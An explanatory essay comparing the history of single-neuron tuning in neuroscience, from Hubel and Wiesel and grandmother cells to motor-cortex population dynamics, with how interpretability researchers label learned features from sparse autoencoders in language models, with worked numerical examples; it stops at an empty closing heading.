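# What the decline of single-neuron tuning in neuroscience teaches about learned features in AI models

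## Tuning curves, population activity and learned features

Single-neuron tuning is how the activity of one nerve cell depends on one variable, such as the angle of a bar of light or the direction in which an arm moves. For several decades, neuroscientists explained the brain largely by working out what each neuron responds to. From about 2007, many began to describe the joint activity of whole populations instead, because most neurons outside the primary sensory areas respond to mixtures of variables, a property known as mixed selectivity. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how artificial neural networks produce their outputs, gave up on single neurons for a similar reason. They now often describe a language model through learned features, which a second, smaller network extracts from the model's internal activity. The two fields often use different words for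 the same mathematics.

### The tuning curve

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a neuron's firing rate is its number of spikes per second. An electrode in the brain picks up spikes from several neighbouring cells at once, so researchers first sort the spikes by shape and assign each to a probable source. They then smooth each cell's spikes over a short window and average across repeated trials (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026, *The geometry of cognition*). A cell that fires eleven spikes in 200 milliseconds has a rate of 55 per second, but it might fire nine in the next trial under identical conditions, which is why researchers average across trials.

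A tuning curve plots a neuron's average response against one variable. Georgopoulos, Kalaska and colleagues (1982), in *On the relations between the direction of two-dimensional arm movements*, and the firing of cells in the motor cortex, measured such curves in monkeys. The animal held a handle at the centre of a board and moved it to whichever of eight surrounding lights came on, the lights standing 45 degrees apart. In most of the cells that preferred a direction, the rate followed a cosine:

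f(θ) = b + m·cos(θ − θp)

Here θ is the direction of the reach, θp the cell's preferred direction, b its average rate over all directions, and m how far the rate rises above that average at the preferred direction. One cell had b = 32.4 and m = 22.5 spikes per second, with θp at 161 degrees, which is to the left and slightly away from the body. The formula gives about 55 spikes per second for a reach in that direction, 48 for a reach 45 degrees to either side, 32 at right angles and 10 in the opposite direction. The ratio m/b, 0.7 for this cell, is a simple measure of selectivity, which is how much more strongly a unit responds to some values than to others.

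The curve is broad. Georgopoulos and colleagues studied 323 cells that were active in the task and found a preferred direction in 241 of them, but only one cell fired for just one of the eight directions. Calling the cell above "a neuron for leftward reaches" therefore leaves out most of what it does. Its rate is also ambiguous, since 48 spikes per second fits a reach at 116 degrees as well as one at 206. In *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) describe the same ambiguity in neurons tuned to the orientation of an edge, and note that reading several neurons together can remove it.

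The same cell's cosine tuning curve can also be written as 32.4 − 21.3·cos θ + 7.3·sin θ, where cos θ and sin θ are the sideways and forward parts of a step of length one. The rate is therefore a weighted sum of two inputs plus a constant. *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, which studies devices that move a cursor using signals from electrodes in the brain, uses this form to fit each channel's tuning by ordinary least squares.

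### Activity space and linear decoding

Bayones and colleagues still regard single-cell measurements as indispensable because they show what a neuron is selective for and how quickly and reliably it responds. For areas where the responses are heterogeneous, they add a description of the whole population. The firing rates of N recorded neurons at one moment are the coordinates of a point in activity space, which has one axis per neuron. That point is the population's state. For example, two motor cells firing at 48 and 32 spikes per second are in the state (48, 32).

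As the direction of the reach turns through a full circle, the state also moves and returns to where it began. Kriegeskorte and Wei show that for two neurons with equally strong cosine curves whose peaks lie a quarter-cycle apart, the states form a perfect circle. Such a curved, low-dimensional surface is called a manifold. The circle's intrinsic dimension is one, because a single number, the angle, locates any point on it. Its embedding dimension is two, because two straight axes are needed to contain it. A large population of narrowly tuned neurons also traces a closed loop, but that loop bends through many more axes, so its embedding dimension is high while its intrinsic dimension is still one.

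The further apart two states lie in this space, the more easily an observer of the neurons can tell the two conditions apart, provided that the noise is equally large in every direction. Where it is not, Kriegeskorte and Wei rescale the space first. They call the full set of distances between pairs of conditions the representational geometry. Cosine similarity, another common measure, depends only on the angle between two states, not on their lengths. The states (10, 20) and (20, 40) are 22.4 apart, but their cosine similarity is 1, the highest possible value, because the second is the same pattern at double strength.

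A linear decoder reads a variable out of the population by multiplying each neuron's rate by a weight and adding up the results. The total is used as an estimate or compared with a threshold. Geometrically, the weights define an axis in activity space, and the decoder projects the population's state onto it. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position and gaze* trained separate decoders to tell left from right for a person's own position, for the positions of chosen and unchosen prey, and for gaze, then compared the four codes by the angles between their axes. Interpretability researchers call the same tool a probe, as He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note in their comparison of the two fields. They also point out that a decoder may rely on something merely correlated with the target, and that even a perfect decoder is no evidence that the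 network uses the information.

### Rotating the axes by 45 degrees

A basis is the set of axes used to describe the activity. The neurons are one basis, and rotating all the axes together about a point gives another that can describe every state equally well. An example with two neurons and two variables shows how much depends on the choice of basis. The variable a is 10 when a light is on and 0 when it is off, and b is the same for a tone (b is no longer the average rate here). Both neurons fire at 20 spikes per second when the light and tone are off. In the original population, neuron 1 adds a to that rate and neuron 2 adds b. In the rotated population, the axes are turned by 45 degrees around the resting state, so neuron 1 fires at 20 + 0.71a + 0.71b and neuron 2 at 20 − 0.71a + 0.71b.

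| Condition | Original neurons 1 and 2 | Rotated neurons 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |
| Light only | 30, 20 | 27.1, 12.9 |
| Tone only | 20, 30 | 27.1, 27.1 |
| Both | 30, 30 | 34.1, 20 |

An experimenter who records the original population one cell at a time will report a light neuron and a tone neuron. In the rotated population, both cells respond to both variables. The first fires at the same rate for the light alone as for the tone alone, and the second fires at the same rate when both are on as when both are off. But in both populations, the distance between "neither" and "light only" is 10, and the distance between "light only" and "tone only" is 14.1. Both variables can also still be decoded. For example, subtracting the second rotated neuron's rate from the first's and multiplying by 0.71 recovers a, which is 10 whenever the light is on and 0 whenever it is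 off.

Kriegeskorte and Wei show that, in general, a set of tuning curves determines the population's geometry, but different sets of curves can give the same geometry. This is because each neuron's curve is the projection of the population's states onto that neuron's axis, and many sets of axes span the same space. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) also describes neurons as linear projections in its account of the population view. In the light and tone example, the mixing is linear because the effects of the two stimuli add. A neuron that fired only when the light and tone occurred together would be nonlinearly mixed, and rotating the axes could not produce its response from the two original cells.

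The neurons' own axes can still matter. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) starts from the fact that a firing rate cannot be negative. The rotated population above is possible only because of its resting rate of 20. Without it, the second neuron would have to fire at −7.1 when the light comes on alone. Adding a constant 7.1 would keep its rate at or above zero, but firing uses energy. If energy use is measured as the sum of the squared rates, as in the paper, and the four conditions are equally common, the separate code uses 100 on average and the shifted, rotated code 150. Dorrell and colleagues prove that when the neurons' responses differ enough from one another, any rotation pushes some rate below zero, and the most efficient populations then all contain the same tuning curves, though possibly in a different order. This gives a reason why single-neuron tuning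 can be informative, which the geometry alone does not. However, the result applies to codes that are optimal under stated assumptions about energy use, and whether a given brain area meets the conditions has to be checked.

### Artificial neurons and activation vectors

An artificial neuron is much simpler than a cell. It multiplies each number in a list by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. With weights 0.5 and −1 and a constant of 0.3, the inputs (2, 1) give an output of 0.3, and the inputs (2, 2) give 0. The calculation before the nonlinear function is the weighted sum that described the motor cell.

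The nonlinear step determines whether the neuron basis has any special status. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) considers a two-layer network without this step. The second layer can undo any rotation of the first layer's activity, leaving the network's output exactly the same, so a single neuron in the first layer has no meaning of its own. If a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, the second layer can no longer undo every rotation. Whether training then aligns anything meaningful with the neuron axes is an empirical question. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compares units across separately trained networks while gradually rotating the axes of one network, and finds that the original axes align at above-chance levels. The axes are therefore not wholly arbitrary, though the match may be far from perfect.

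A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers, the activation vector h, and every layer adds its output to h. This running vector is called the residual stream. In the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, h has 768 entries. The vector h is a state in activity space in the sense used above, but its entries are not the outputs of neurons with a nonlinear step, so there is even less reason to expect any one entry to have a meaning.

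### The sparse autoencoder

If the given axes are uninformative, one can search for better ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rebuild h from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. In the form that Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, set out, with slightly different letters, it has two steps and a training target:

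z = σ(Wh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α·S(z)

In the first step, the encoder, each row of W forms a weighted sum of the entries of h, b adds a constant, and σ sets negative or small results to zero. Each entry of z therefore has the form of an artificial neuron. The second step rebuilds h by multiplying each active entry of z by its column of D, then adding the results and a constant c. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus α times a penalty S(z) on activity, which is often the sum of the entries of z. A learned feature is one entry of the dictionary, consisting of an activation value in z and a direction in D.

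Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries. Gerasimov and colleagues mostly used this kind, training on GPT-2's seventh layer with 16,384 features and k = 64, so that an average feature is active at about one token in 256. The dictionary has far more features than h has entries. They call this in some ways the opposite of dimensionality reduction in neuroscience, where the analyst usually assumes fewer underlying factors than neurons. The reason for using so many features is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap.

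The light and tone example shows what the sparsity term does. In the rotated population, "light only" is the state (7.1, −7.1) after the resting rate is subtracted. A dictionary with one unit-length direction for the light and another for the tone rebuilds this state from a single entry of 10. A dictionary with unit-length directions running forwards and backwards along each neuron's axis needs two entries of 7.1, or 14.1 in total. Both rebuild the state with zero squared error, so the first dictionary scores better only because its sparsity penalty is smaller.

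When both stimuli are on, however, the state is (14.1, 0), and the penalty is higher for the separate directions (20) than for the neuron axes (14.1). Separate features therefore give a lower total penalty only if the light and the tone occur singly more than about 1.4 times as often as they occur together. A dictionary with spare entries could reduce the penalty further by giving the combination its own direction. The features an SAE learns thus depend on how often things occur together in the data, and they may not match the variables a person would have listed.

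### Reading a feature from its strongest examples

Features come out of training without labels, so researchers have to find out what each one responds to. They run the model on a large body of text, record the feature's activation at every token, and read the passages where it is highest. If nearly all of those passages are about bridges, they label it a bridge feature. A second language model often writes the label, and an automated test measures how well the label predicts which other passages activate the feature.

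Labeling a feature from its top examples is the counterpart of measuring a tuning curve. Tokens in their context correspond to reaches, the activation value to the firing rate, and the label to the preferred direction. But Georgopoulos and colleagues measured the response to all eight directions, including those the cell responded to least, while a list of top examples covers only the strongest responses. If they had kept only the trials with the highest rates, they would have seen a cell for leftward reaches and missed that it still fires 32 times a second for reaches at right angles to its preferred direction.

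To measure a tuning curve, the experimenter must choose a variable in advance, and the curve may look flat or erratic if the neuron tracks a different one. With top examples, the researcher looks at the passages in a body of text that most activate a feature, then guesses the variable afterwards and is free to pick any that seems to fit. Both methods record when a unit is active, but neither tests how silencing it would affect the network.

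Which of neuroscientists' errors with tuned neurons do researchers repeat when they explain AI models through learned features, and which do they avoid? How does the return to individual neurons in language models, which began in 2026, change the answer?

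## 1959 to 2005: the single neuron as a feature detector

In 1959, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported that the frog's retina has five classes of output cell, each of which responds to a different pattern of light in space and time. Engineers were then beginning to see such "feature extraction" as a necessary first step in recognising patterns. Horace Barlow, a British vision scientist, had recorded from the same cells, and in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969) he recalled that he had at first believed little of the report. By 1972 he had come round, and that year he wrote the manifesto for treating single neurons as feature detectors.

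### Oriented bars, hands and faces

Also in 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published recordings from the cat's primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Spots of light, which drive retinal cells well, had little effect there. They got their first strong response by accident, when they pushed a glass slide into the projector and its edge cast a faint line across the screen. The cell fired when the line lay at one angle and stopped when they turned it.

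A cell's receptive field is the part of the scene, and the pattern of light within it, that affects the cell's firing. In 1962, Hubel and Wiesel divided V1 cells into two types. A simple cell's field has side-by-side strips where light raises or lowers its firing, so a bar has to be at the right angle and in the right place to excite the cell. A complex cell responds to a bar at the right angle anywhere in its field. They proposed that a simple cell adds up inputs from cells whose round receptive fields lie in a row, and that a complex cell adds up inputs from simple cells.

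Later researchers turned this scheme into equations. In the version that Carandini, Demb and colleagues (2005), in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, review, a simple cell's rate is

r = f(Σ k(x,y)·I(x,y))

where I is the brightness of the image at each point, k is the cell's weight for that point, and f sets negative totals to zero and squares the rest. This is the weighted sum of an artificial neuron, applied to pixels. A complex cell has two striped filters, k₁ and k₂, with the stripes shifted by a quarter of a cycle:

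r = (Σ k₁·I)² + (Σ k₂·I)²

When a striped pattern drifts across the field, the first sum follows a cosine and the second a sine. Their squares add up to a constant, so if the stripes are at the right angle, the cell fires at the same rate wherever they are.

This convinced people because an experimenter with one electrode could measure a receptive field in an afternoon, and the wiring scheme offered a mechanism for it. The tuning also had a layout, with cells stacked above one another in V1 sharing a preferred angle. Carandini and colleagues recall that a phenomenon was particularly worth publishing if the receptive field model could not predict it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, call measuring single-neuron responses the canonical first approach to the nervous system and credit it with several Nobel Prizes.

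Charles Gross and colleagues took the method to the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a much later stage of visual processing that monkeys need for recognising objects. One cell there responded to none of the bars and spots they tried, then fired when someone waved a hand in front of the screen. Nobody had planned to test hands, and without this accident they would have classed the cell as unresponsive. *Visual properties of neurons in inferotemporal cortex of the macaque* (Gross, Rocha-Miranda and Bender, 1972) reported that the more closely a paper cutout resembled a monkey's hand, the more the cell fired. *Visual properties of neurons in a polysensory area in superior temporal sulcus of the macaque* (Bruce, Desimone and Gross, 1981) then described cells that responded to faces and lost most of their response when the experimenters scrambled the features. The hand and face cells extended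 the idea of a feature detector from edges to whole objects.

### Barlow's neuron doctrine

In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception. He formulated it as five propositions, which he called dogmas:

1. To understand the nervous system, one has to look at interactions between cells, because behaviour depends on how these are organised. Coarser and finer levels of description are the wrong place to look.
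2. Sensory systems represent the stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible.
3. Experience and development match each neuron's "trigger feature", the pattern that makes it fire, to patterns that recur in the animal's surroundings.
4. A perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of the very many high-level neurons, each of which stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word.
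5. The faster such a neuron fires, the more certain it is that its trigger feature is present.

Barlow expected several neurons to be active together in any perception, much as a sentence needs several words. Many experimenters worked from a simpler view. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the view that the single neuron is the functional unit of the brain and that one feature defines its function. On this view, a population must divide into categories of specialised cells.

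The claim about certainty is hard to defend in the middle temporal area, a part of the visual cortex whose cells are sensitive to the direction and speed of moving objects. A cell's average firing rate there depends on the direction of motion, but it also rises with contrast, and responses to the same stimulus vary considerably between repetitions, as Monash University's *Visual cortical neurons* explains. A faint object moving in the cell's preferred direction can therefore produce the same rate as a bright one moving in a slightly different direction. An observer of that cell alone cannot tell them apart, which is the same ambiguity as in the motor cell's cosine curve.

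### Edge detectors from sparse coding

The proposition about using few active neurons fared better. Bruno Olshausen and David Field gave it a mathematical form in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images* (1996). They described a small patch of a photograph, I(x,y), as a sum of patterns φᵢ(x,y), each multiplied by a coefficient aᵢ, and searched for the patterns and coefficients that minimise

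E = Σ [I(x,y) − Σᵢ aᵢ·φᵢ(x,y)]² + λ·Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The two terms, a squared reconstruction error and a penalty on activity, are the same as those in the sparse autoencoder's loss. λ sets the weight of the penalty and σ sets its scale. One of the functions they used for S was log(1 + x²), which penalizes a few large coefficients less than many moderate ones. If λ and σ are both 1, a single coefficient of 10 adds a penalty of 4.6, while four coefficients of 5, which have the same sum of squares, add a total of 13.0.

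The algorithm first finds the best coefficients for each patch while holding the patterns fixed. It then changes the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error and repeats both steps on new patches. Olshausen and Field started with random patterns and used patches of 16 by 16 pixels from photographs of natural scenes. The objective contains no term for edges, yet the patterns turned into short striped segments, each with its own position, angle and width, much like the receptive fields of simple cells. Such photographs are full of edges, and a few segments at the right angle can rebuild an edge that would otherwise take many pixels. Principal component analysis, which minimises the reconstruction error without a sparsity penalty, produces patterns that spread across the whole patch and don't resemble the receptive fields of simple cells.

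*Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, a longer paper by Olshausen and Field (1997), examined codes with more patterns than the effective number of dimensions in the images. Such patterns overlap, so many combinations of them can rebuild the same patch, and the sparsity penalty determines which combination is used. A coefficient therefore depends both on how well its own pattern matches the image and on whether another pattern matches better. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that sparse autoencoders descend directly from this work.

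The 1996 result gave a reason for cells to be tuned to edges, which a catalogue of receptive fields could not do. It is weaker evidence that V1 uses sparse coding. Algorithms that look for statistically independent components in photographs find very similar patterns, so the match with V1 is not specific to sparsity. The result also reproduced the simple cell as earlier experimenters had described it, and they based their description on the cells they had managed to find.

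### Cells that respond to one person

The most famous single neurons were recorded in people with epilepsy. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, to locate the source of a patient's seizures, and researchers can use the same electrodes to record neurons. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded 993 units in eight patients. Of these, 343 were clearly single cells, and the rest were small clusters whose spikes they could not separate. They showed an average of about 94 pictures in a first session, then several different views of whatever had produced a response in a second.

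Of the 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to different pictures of the same person, landmark, animal or object. One unit in the hippocampus, tested with 87 pictures, fired for every picture of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, but hardly at all for other people or for pictures of her with Brad Pitt. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, for a drawing of her and for her written name. A drawing and a written name look almost nothing alike, so this unit appears to have tracked the person rather than the image.

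A unit that responded to only one person in the test may also have responded to others who weren't shown. If each unit responded to exactly one of the 10,000 or more people and things that an adult can recognise, a set of 94 pictures would include the right one less than 1% of the time, and about 9 of the 993 units would have responded instead of 132. For 132 to respond, the average unit would have to respond to about 15 in every 10,000 things. This figure is rough because a cluster combines several cells and the choice of pictures partly reflected the patients' own interests, both of which raise the number of responses. *Sparse representation in the human medial temporal lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006) used a fuller probabilistic model and estimated that a neuron there responds to around 0.5% of stimuli, which is 50 to 150 things for someone who can recognise between 10,000 and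 30,000. *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (Quian Quiroga, Kreiman and colleagues, 2008) notes that the Aniston unit also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the series *Friends*.

Lettvin popularized the term "grandmother cell" in his lectures around 1969. Taken literally, it means a cell that responds to one's grandmother and nothing else, and is the only cell that does so. The recordings count against both parts of this definition. If only one cell among hundreds of millions responded to Jennifer Aniston, an electrode would almost never end up next to it. Researchers now usually speak of concept cells, a term that leaves open how many concepts each cell responds to and how many cells share a concept. Vaccari and colleagues treat the Aniston neuron as a rare extreme in a population where most cells respond to mixtures.

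Theory allows for something close to the literal version. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions about the data, the most economical code gives each neuron exactly one underlying variable if activity cannot be negative and the network has exactly as many neurons as variables. With fewer neurons than variables, the most economical code is generally not even a weighted sum of the variables. Nobody knows how many variables a person's memory involves, so we cannot use the theorem to determine which case applies to the hippocampus.

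### How little of V1 the recordings covered

In *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* (2005), Olshausen and Field questioned how much anyone knew about the cells they had modelled nine years before. They concluded that as much as 85% of what V1 does remained unexplained.

Their first concern was how experimenters chose cells. An electrode outside a cell detects it only when it fires, and an experimenter typically lowered the electrode while bars drifted across the screen, stopping at a cell that responded vigorously. Studies of the brain's energy supply suggest that neurons in the primate cortex fire less than about once per second on average, but many cells in published studies fired well above that rate even without a stimulus. In *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, the talk that accompanied an earlier version of the paper, Olshausen assumes that firing rates follow an exponential distribution,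 with many quiet cells and few busy ones. If the mean is one spike per second and an experimenter notices only cells that fire faster than that, the experimenter misses 63% of the population. The remaining cells average two spikes per second, and the experimenter cannot tell from their recordings that the others were missed.

Researchers who study AI models do not have this problem, at least in its original form. They can record every artificial neuron or learned feature, including those that are almost always inactive, at every token.

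The choice of stimuli is harder to avoid. A patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 levels of grey has 2³⁸⁴ possible versions, more than 10¹⁰⁰, so no experiment can try them all. V1 researchers mostly used spots, bars and gratings. These suit a linear system because its response to any image follows from its responses to the parts, but this is not necessarily true of a nonlinear system. Olshausen and Field also suspected that the division into simple and complex cells might be partly a product of the bars and the measures that researchers used to classify the cells. A body of text is far richer than a set of gratings, but a feature's strongest examples can still only come from the text that researchers chose to run.

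A receptive field that depends only on the image also leaves out context, which includes most of what drives the cell. In the layer of V1 that receives signals from the eyes, less than 5% of the excitatory input comes from the relay station that passes on those signals, and most of the rest comes from other cortical cells.

The figure of 85% comes from two estimates. In his talk, Olshausen estimates that experimenters missed 5 to 10% of neurons because their electrical signals were small, another 5 to 10% because they did not respond to the stimuli, and 50 to 60% because their firing rates were low. Allowing for some overlap, he calls 40% a generous estimate of the share of the population that had been adequately sampled. The standard models explained 30 to 40% of the variance in those cells' responses to natural scenes. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.3 or 0.4 gives 0.12 to 0.16, which leaves about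 85% unexplained.

This rough calculation counts every missed neuron as completely unexplained. If the missed neurons behave like the recorded ones, the unexplained share drops to between 60 and 70%, which is still most of V1. Random variation in firing does not account for this gap, because Carandini and colleagues estimate that the standard models capture only about 35% of the variance that any model could in principle explain. The same review gives about 80% for the retina, though with simple laboratory stimuli, and about 10% for V4, which is further along the visual pathway, so single-neuron models worked best close to the eye.

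Some of Olshausen's co-authors on the review did not share his pessimism. They preferred to build models from simple stimuli and use natural scenes only as a test. They pointed to Hodgkin and Huxley, who clamped a cell's voltage, which never happens in nature, and so worked out how nerve impulses arise. Also, no one had yet used natural movies to test a V1 model that included most of the known nonlinear effects. The models might therefore have scored poorly because they were unfinished, not because they were based on a mistaken idea of what a V1 cell does.

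Köster and Olshausen (2013), in *Testing our conceptual understanding of V1 function*, later recorded from all layers of the cat's V1 at once, without searching for responsive cells. They showed natural movies and tested how well different models could predict whether each of 103 cells would fire in a given 20-millisecond window. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the scores for most cells were close to 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.6, which they admit is arbitrary, 62% of the cells in the input layer counted as visually responsive, but only 8% of those in the deepest layer. A flexible nonlinear model predicted 94 of the 103 cells better than the linear receptive field did, but usually still not well. The cats were under anaesthesia and their responsiveness changed from minute to minute, which probably lowered the scores. On the other hand, the study still excluded cells that fired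 less than once per second, the group Olshausen and Field had worried about most.

A much larger survey, the Allen Brain Observatory, recorded about 60,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex without selecting for those that fit the textbook model. According to Technology Networks' *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way We Thought*, fewer than 10% of them followed that model. About two-thirds of the others responded reliably to something, but in more specialised ways than the model predicts, and the remaining third did not respond reliably to any of the stimuli. Mice have much coarser vision than cats or monkeys, so the percentages may not apply to those animals.

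Researchers also selected which cells to report. Vaccari and colleagues write that many older studies of the parietal cortex, which combines vision with movement, presented the rare cells with something like a receptive field as representative of the whole area. They add that some of these cells may have had mixed selectivity that went unnoticed because researchers tested too few variables, and they recommend tasks complex enough to reveal the other responses.

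## 1986 to 2019: motor cortex and the move from tuning to dynamics

Experimenters can choose what an animal sees when they study V1, but in motor cortex, which sends commands towards the muscles, the variable of interest is the animal's own movement. When a monkey reaches to the left, the direction and speed of its hand, the angles of its joints and the activity of many muscles all change together, so a cell that tracks one of them will seem to track the others too. Researchers argued for decades over which of these variables the cells encode, but many dropped the question after 2012.

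### The population vector

Cells in motor cortex have broad cosine tuning curves, yet a monkey can move its arm very precisely. Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, showed that a group of cells predicts the direction of a reach in three-dimensional space far better than the broad tuning of any one cell would suggest. They treated each cell as an arrow along its preferred direction and added up the arrows:

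P = Σᵢ (rᵢ − bᵢ)·Cᵢ

Here rᵢ is the cell's firing rate, bᵢ is its average rate over all directions, and Cᵢ is a vector of length one in its preferred direction. If the cell fires below its average, its contribution to the sum points opposite to its preferred direction. The sum P is the population vector.

Suppose that four cells have an average rate of 30 spikes per second and that each rises by 20 at its preferred direction. For a reach at 30 degrees, the calculation on a flat surface is:

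| Preferred direction | Rate | Rate minus average | Arrow (sideways, forward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 47.3 | 17.3 | (17.3, 0) |
| 90° | 40 | 10 | (0, 10) |
| 180° | 12.7 | −17.3 | (17.3, 0) |
| 270° | 20 | −10 | (0, 10) |

The arrows add up to (34.6, 20), which points at exactly 30 degrees. If noise adds 5 spikes per second to the first cell, the sum points at about 27 degrees instead. With hundreds of cells, such errors largely cancel.

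The method works only if the preferred directions are spread evenly. With three such cells at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the same reach gives a vector at 37 degrees, because the cells cluster on one side. A linear decoder with fitted weights avoids this error. In later recordings, the population vector pointed in the direction of the reach well before the arm moved, so it seemed to reveal the monkey's plan. But the population vector still relied on tuning curves, because each cell kept a fixed preferred direction.

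### Direction, force, muscles or posture

As Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi argued in 1988, an accurate population vector does not show that the cells encode direction. Suppose a cell's firing rate follows how fast one muscle shortens. Over a short reach, the shortening is a weighted sum of the hand's sideways and forward movement, and a cosine tuning curve for direction is the same kind of sum. The cell would therefore fit into a population vector even though it tracks a muscle.

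Experimenters tried to separate the variables. In the 1960s, Edward Evarts recorded from single cells in moving monkeys and used weights to change the force that a movement required. The activity of many cells changed with the force (reviewed in Georgopoulos, 1994, *New Concepts in Generation of Movement*). Kakei, Hoffman and Strick (1999) had monkeys make the same wrist movements with the forearm in different postures. Some cells' preferred directions turned with the muscles, while others stayed almost fixed in space.

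*Movement Parameters and Neural Activity in Motor Cortex and Area 5* (Ashe and Georgopoulos, 1994) used regression to model each cell's firing as a weighted sum of the target's direction and the hand's position, velocity and acceleration, with a time shift of up to 200 milliseconds either way. Such regressions commonly found the strongest correlation with direction and the weakest with acceleration. Because force is proportional to acceleration, some researchers concluded that the cells did not mainly encode force. But a muscle pulls less strongly while it is shortening, so a cell that drives it must fire more during a fast movement to produce the same force, and its firing rate will correlate with velocity. Emanuel Todorov showed in 2000 that a model in which motor cortex simply activates muscles can reproduce many of the reported correlations with hand movement.

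Eberhard Fetz, who recorded from motor cortex, had argued in 1992 that the cells might not encode movement parameters at all. Experimenters tended to select neurons with a recognisable relation to the task and ignore the rest. In *Saving the baby* (1992), his reply to critics, Fetz added that the more tasks researchers use to check what a cell encodes, the fewer cells pass. Of the 44 neurons that *Neuronal multipotentiality* (1992) compared across tasks, half were consistent for the direction of force and a third for its magnitude, and the time course of their firing showed little consistency.

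Fetz gave the example of the force a muscle exerts when held still. A motor unit, which is a motor neuron and the muscle fibres it controls, becomes active only above a certain force, and its activity then levels off. The activity of some cortical cells changes almost linearly with force over a much wider range. If researchers ranked all these cells by how well their activity correlates with force, the motor neurons that produce the force would rank below those cortical cells. A high correlation is therefore poor evidence of what a cell does.

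Fetz wanted to keep recording single cells, but also to build network models that perform the same task and trace through their connections what each unit contributes. Units that look wrong on their own might have errors that cancel in the output. Critics replied that picking out model units that resemble neurons invites the same selection bias, and Fetz agreed that both the model units and the recorded neurons would have to be representative. Researchers who study AI models already have every connection, as Fetz wanted, but labeling a feature by the examples that activate it most strongly doesn't use those connections.

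### Cells without a fixed preferred direction

If reaches vary from trial to trial, averaging blurs any rapid change in a cell's firing. For *Temporal Complexity and Heterogeneity of Single-Neuron Activity in Premotor and Motor Cortex*, Churchland and Shenoy (2007) therefore trained monkeys to reach at two instructed speeds, with nearly the same velocity profile each time. The cells were clearly tuned to direction, but their preferred directions often changed over time or with the speed or distance of the reach. Many cells' rates rose and fell several times during one reach, and it was not unusual for a cell to have a pattern no other recorded cell shared. The cells' firing patterns rarely, if ever, matched the activity of individual muscles.

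These responses also spanned many more dimensions than a moderate number of movement parameters would produce, although researchers later disputed how to count dimensions. Adding parameters to the tuning curves would therefore not have helped much unless the number of parameters became very large.

The change in tuning between planning and moving was especially hard to reconcile with the population vector. In these experiments, the monkey sees the target, waits for a signal and then reaches. Most cells are active during both the wait and the reach, but a later study from the same group found that the correlation between a cell's tuning in the two periods was close to zero on average. A cell that prefers leftward reaches during the wait may prefer any direction during the reach, so its preferred direction in the population vector, Cᵢ, has no single value.

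### From tuning to a rule for the next state

Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, set two equations side by side. The tuning view makes each neuron's rate a function of movement parameters:

rₙ(t) = fₙ(parameter 1(t), parameter 2(t), …)

The dynamical view describes how the state of the whole population changes:

dr/dt = f(r(t)) + u(t)

Here r is the population's state, dr/dt is its rate of change, and u is any outside input. A pendulum works this way, since its present position and velocity determine where it goes next. On this view, activity during the wait sets the starting state, and the circuit's dynamics determine the activity that follows.

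The simplest version leaves out the input and makes the rule linear:

dx/dt = Mx

where x is the state in a few dimensions and M a fixed table of numbers. In two dimensions, for example, M can give dx₁/dt = −ω·x₂ and dx₂/dt = ω·x₁. The change is then always at right angles to the state, so the state circles the origin at a constant distance. With ω = 12 radians per second, which is about the speed that Churchland and colleagues found in one monkey, a full turn takes 524 milliseconds.

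Suppose that a plan to reach right starts the state at (10, 0) and a plan to reach left starts it at (−10, 0). A cell with a resting rate of 20 adds x₁ to that rate:

| Time after the start | State, right | State, left | Cell's rate, right | Cell's rate, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | (10, 0) | (−10, 0) | 30 | 10 |
| 131 ms | (0, 10) | (0, −10) | 20 | 20 |
| 262 ms | (−10, 0) | (10, 0) | 10 | 30 |

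An experimenter would find that the cell prefers rightward reaches at the start, has no preference at 131 milliseconds, and prefers leftward reaches at 262 milliseconds. Its tuning reverses even though M stays the same and contains no term for direction. A standard sparse autoencoder processes one activation vector at a time, so, like a tuning curve, it does not capture how one state leads to the next.

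### Rotations in nine sets of recordings

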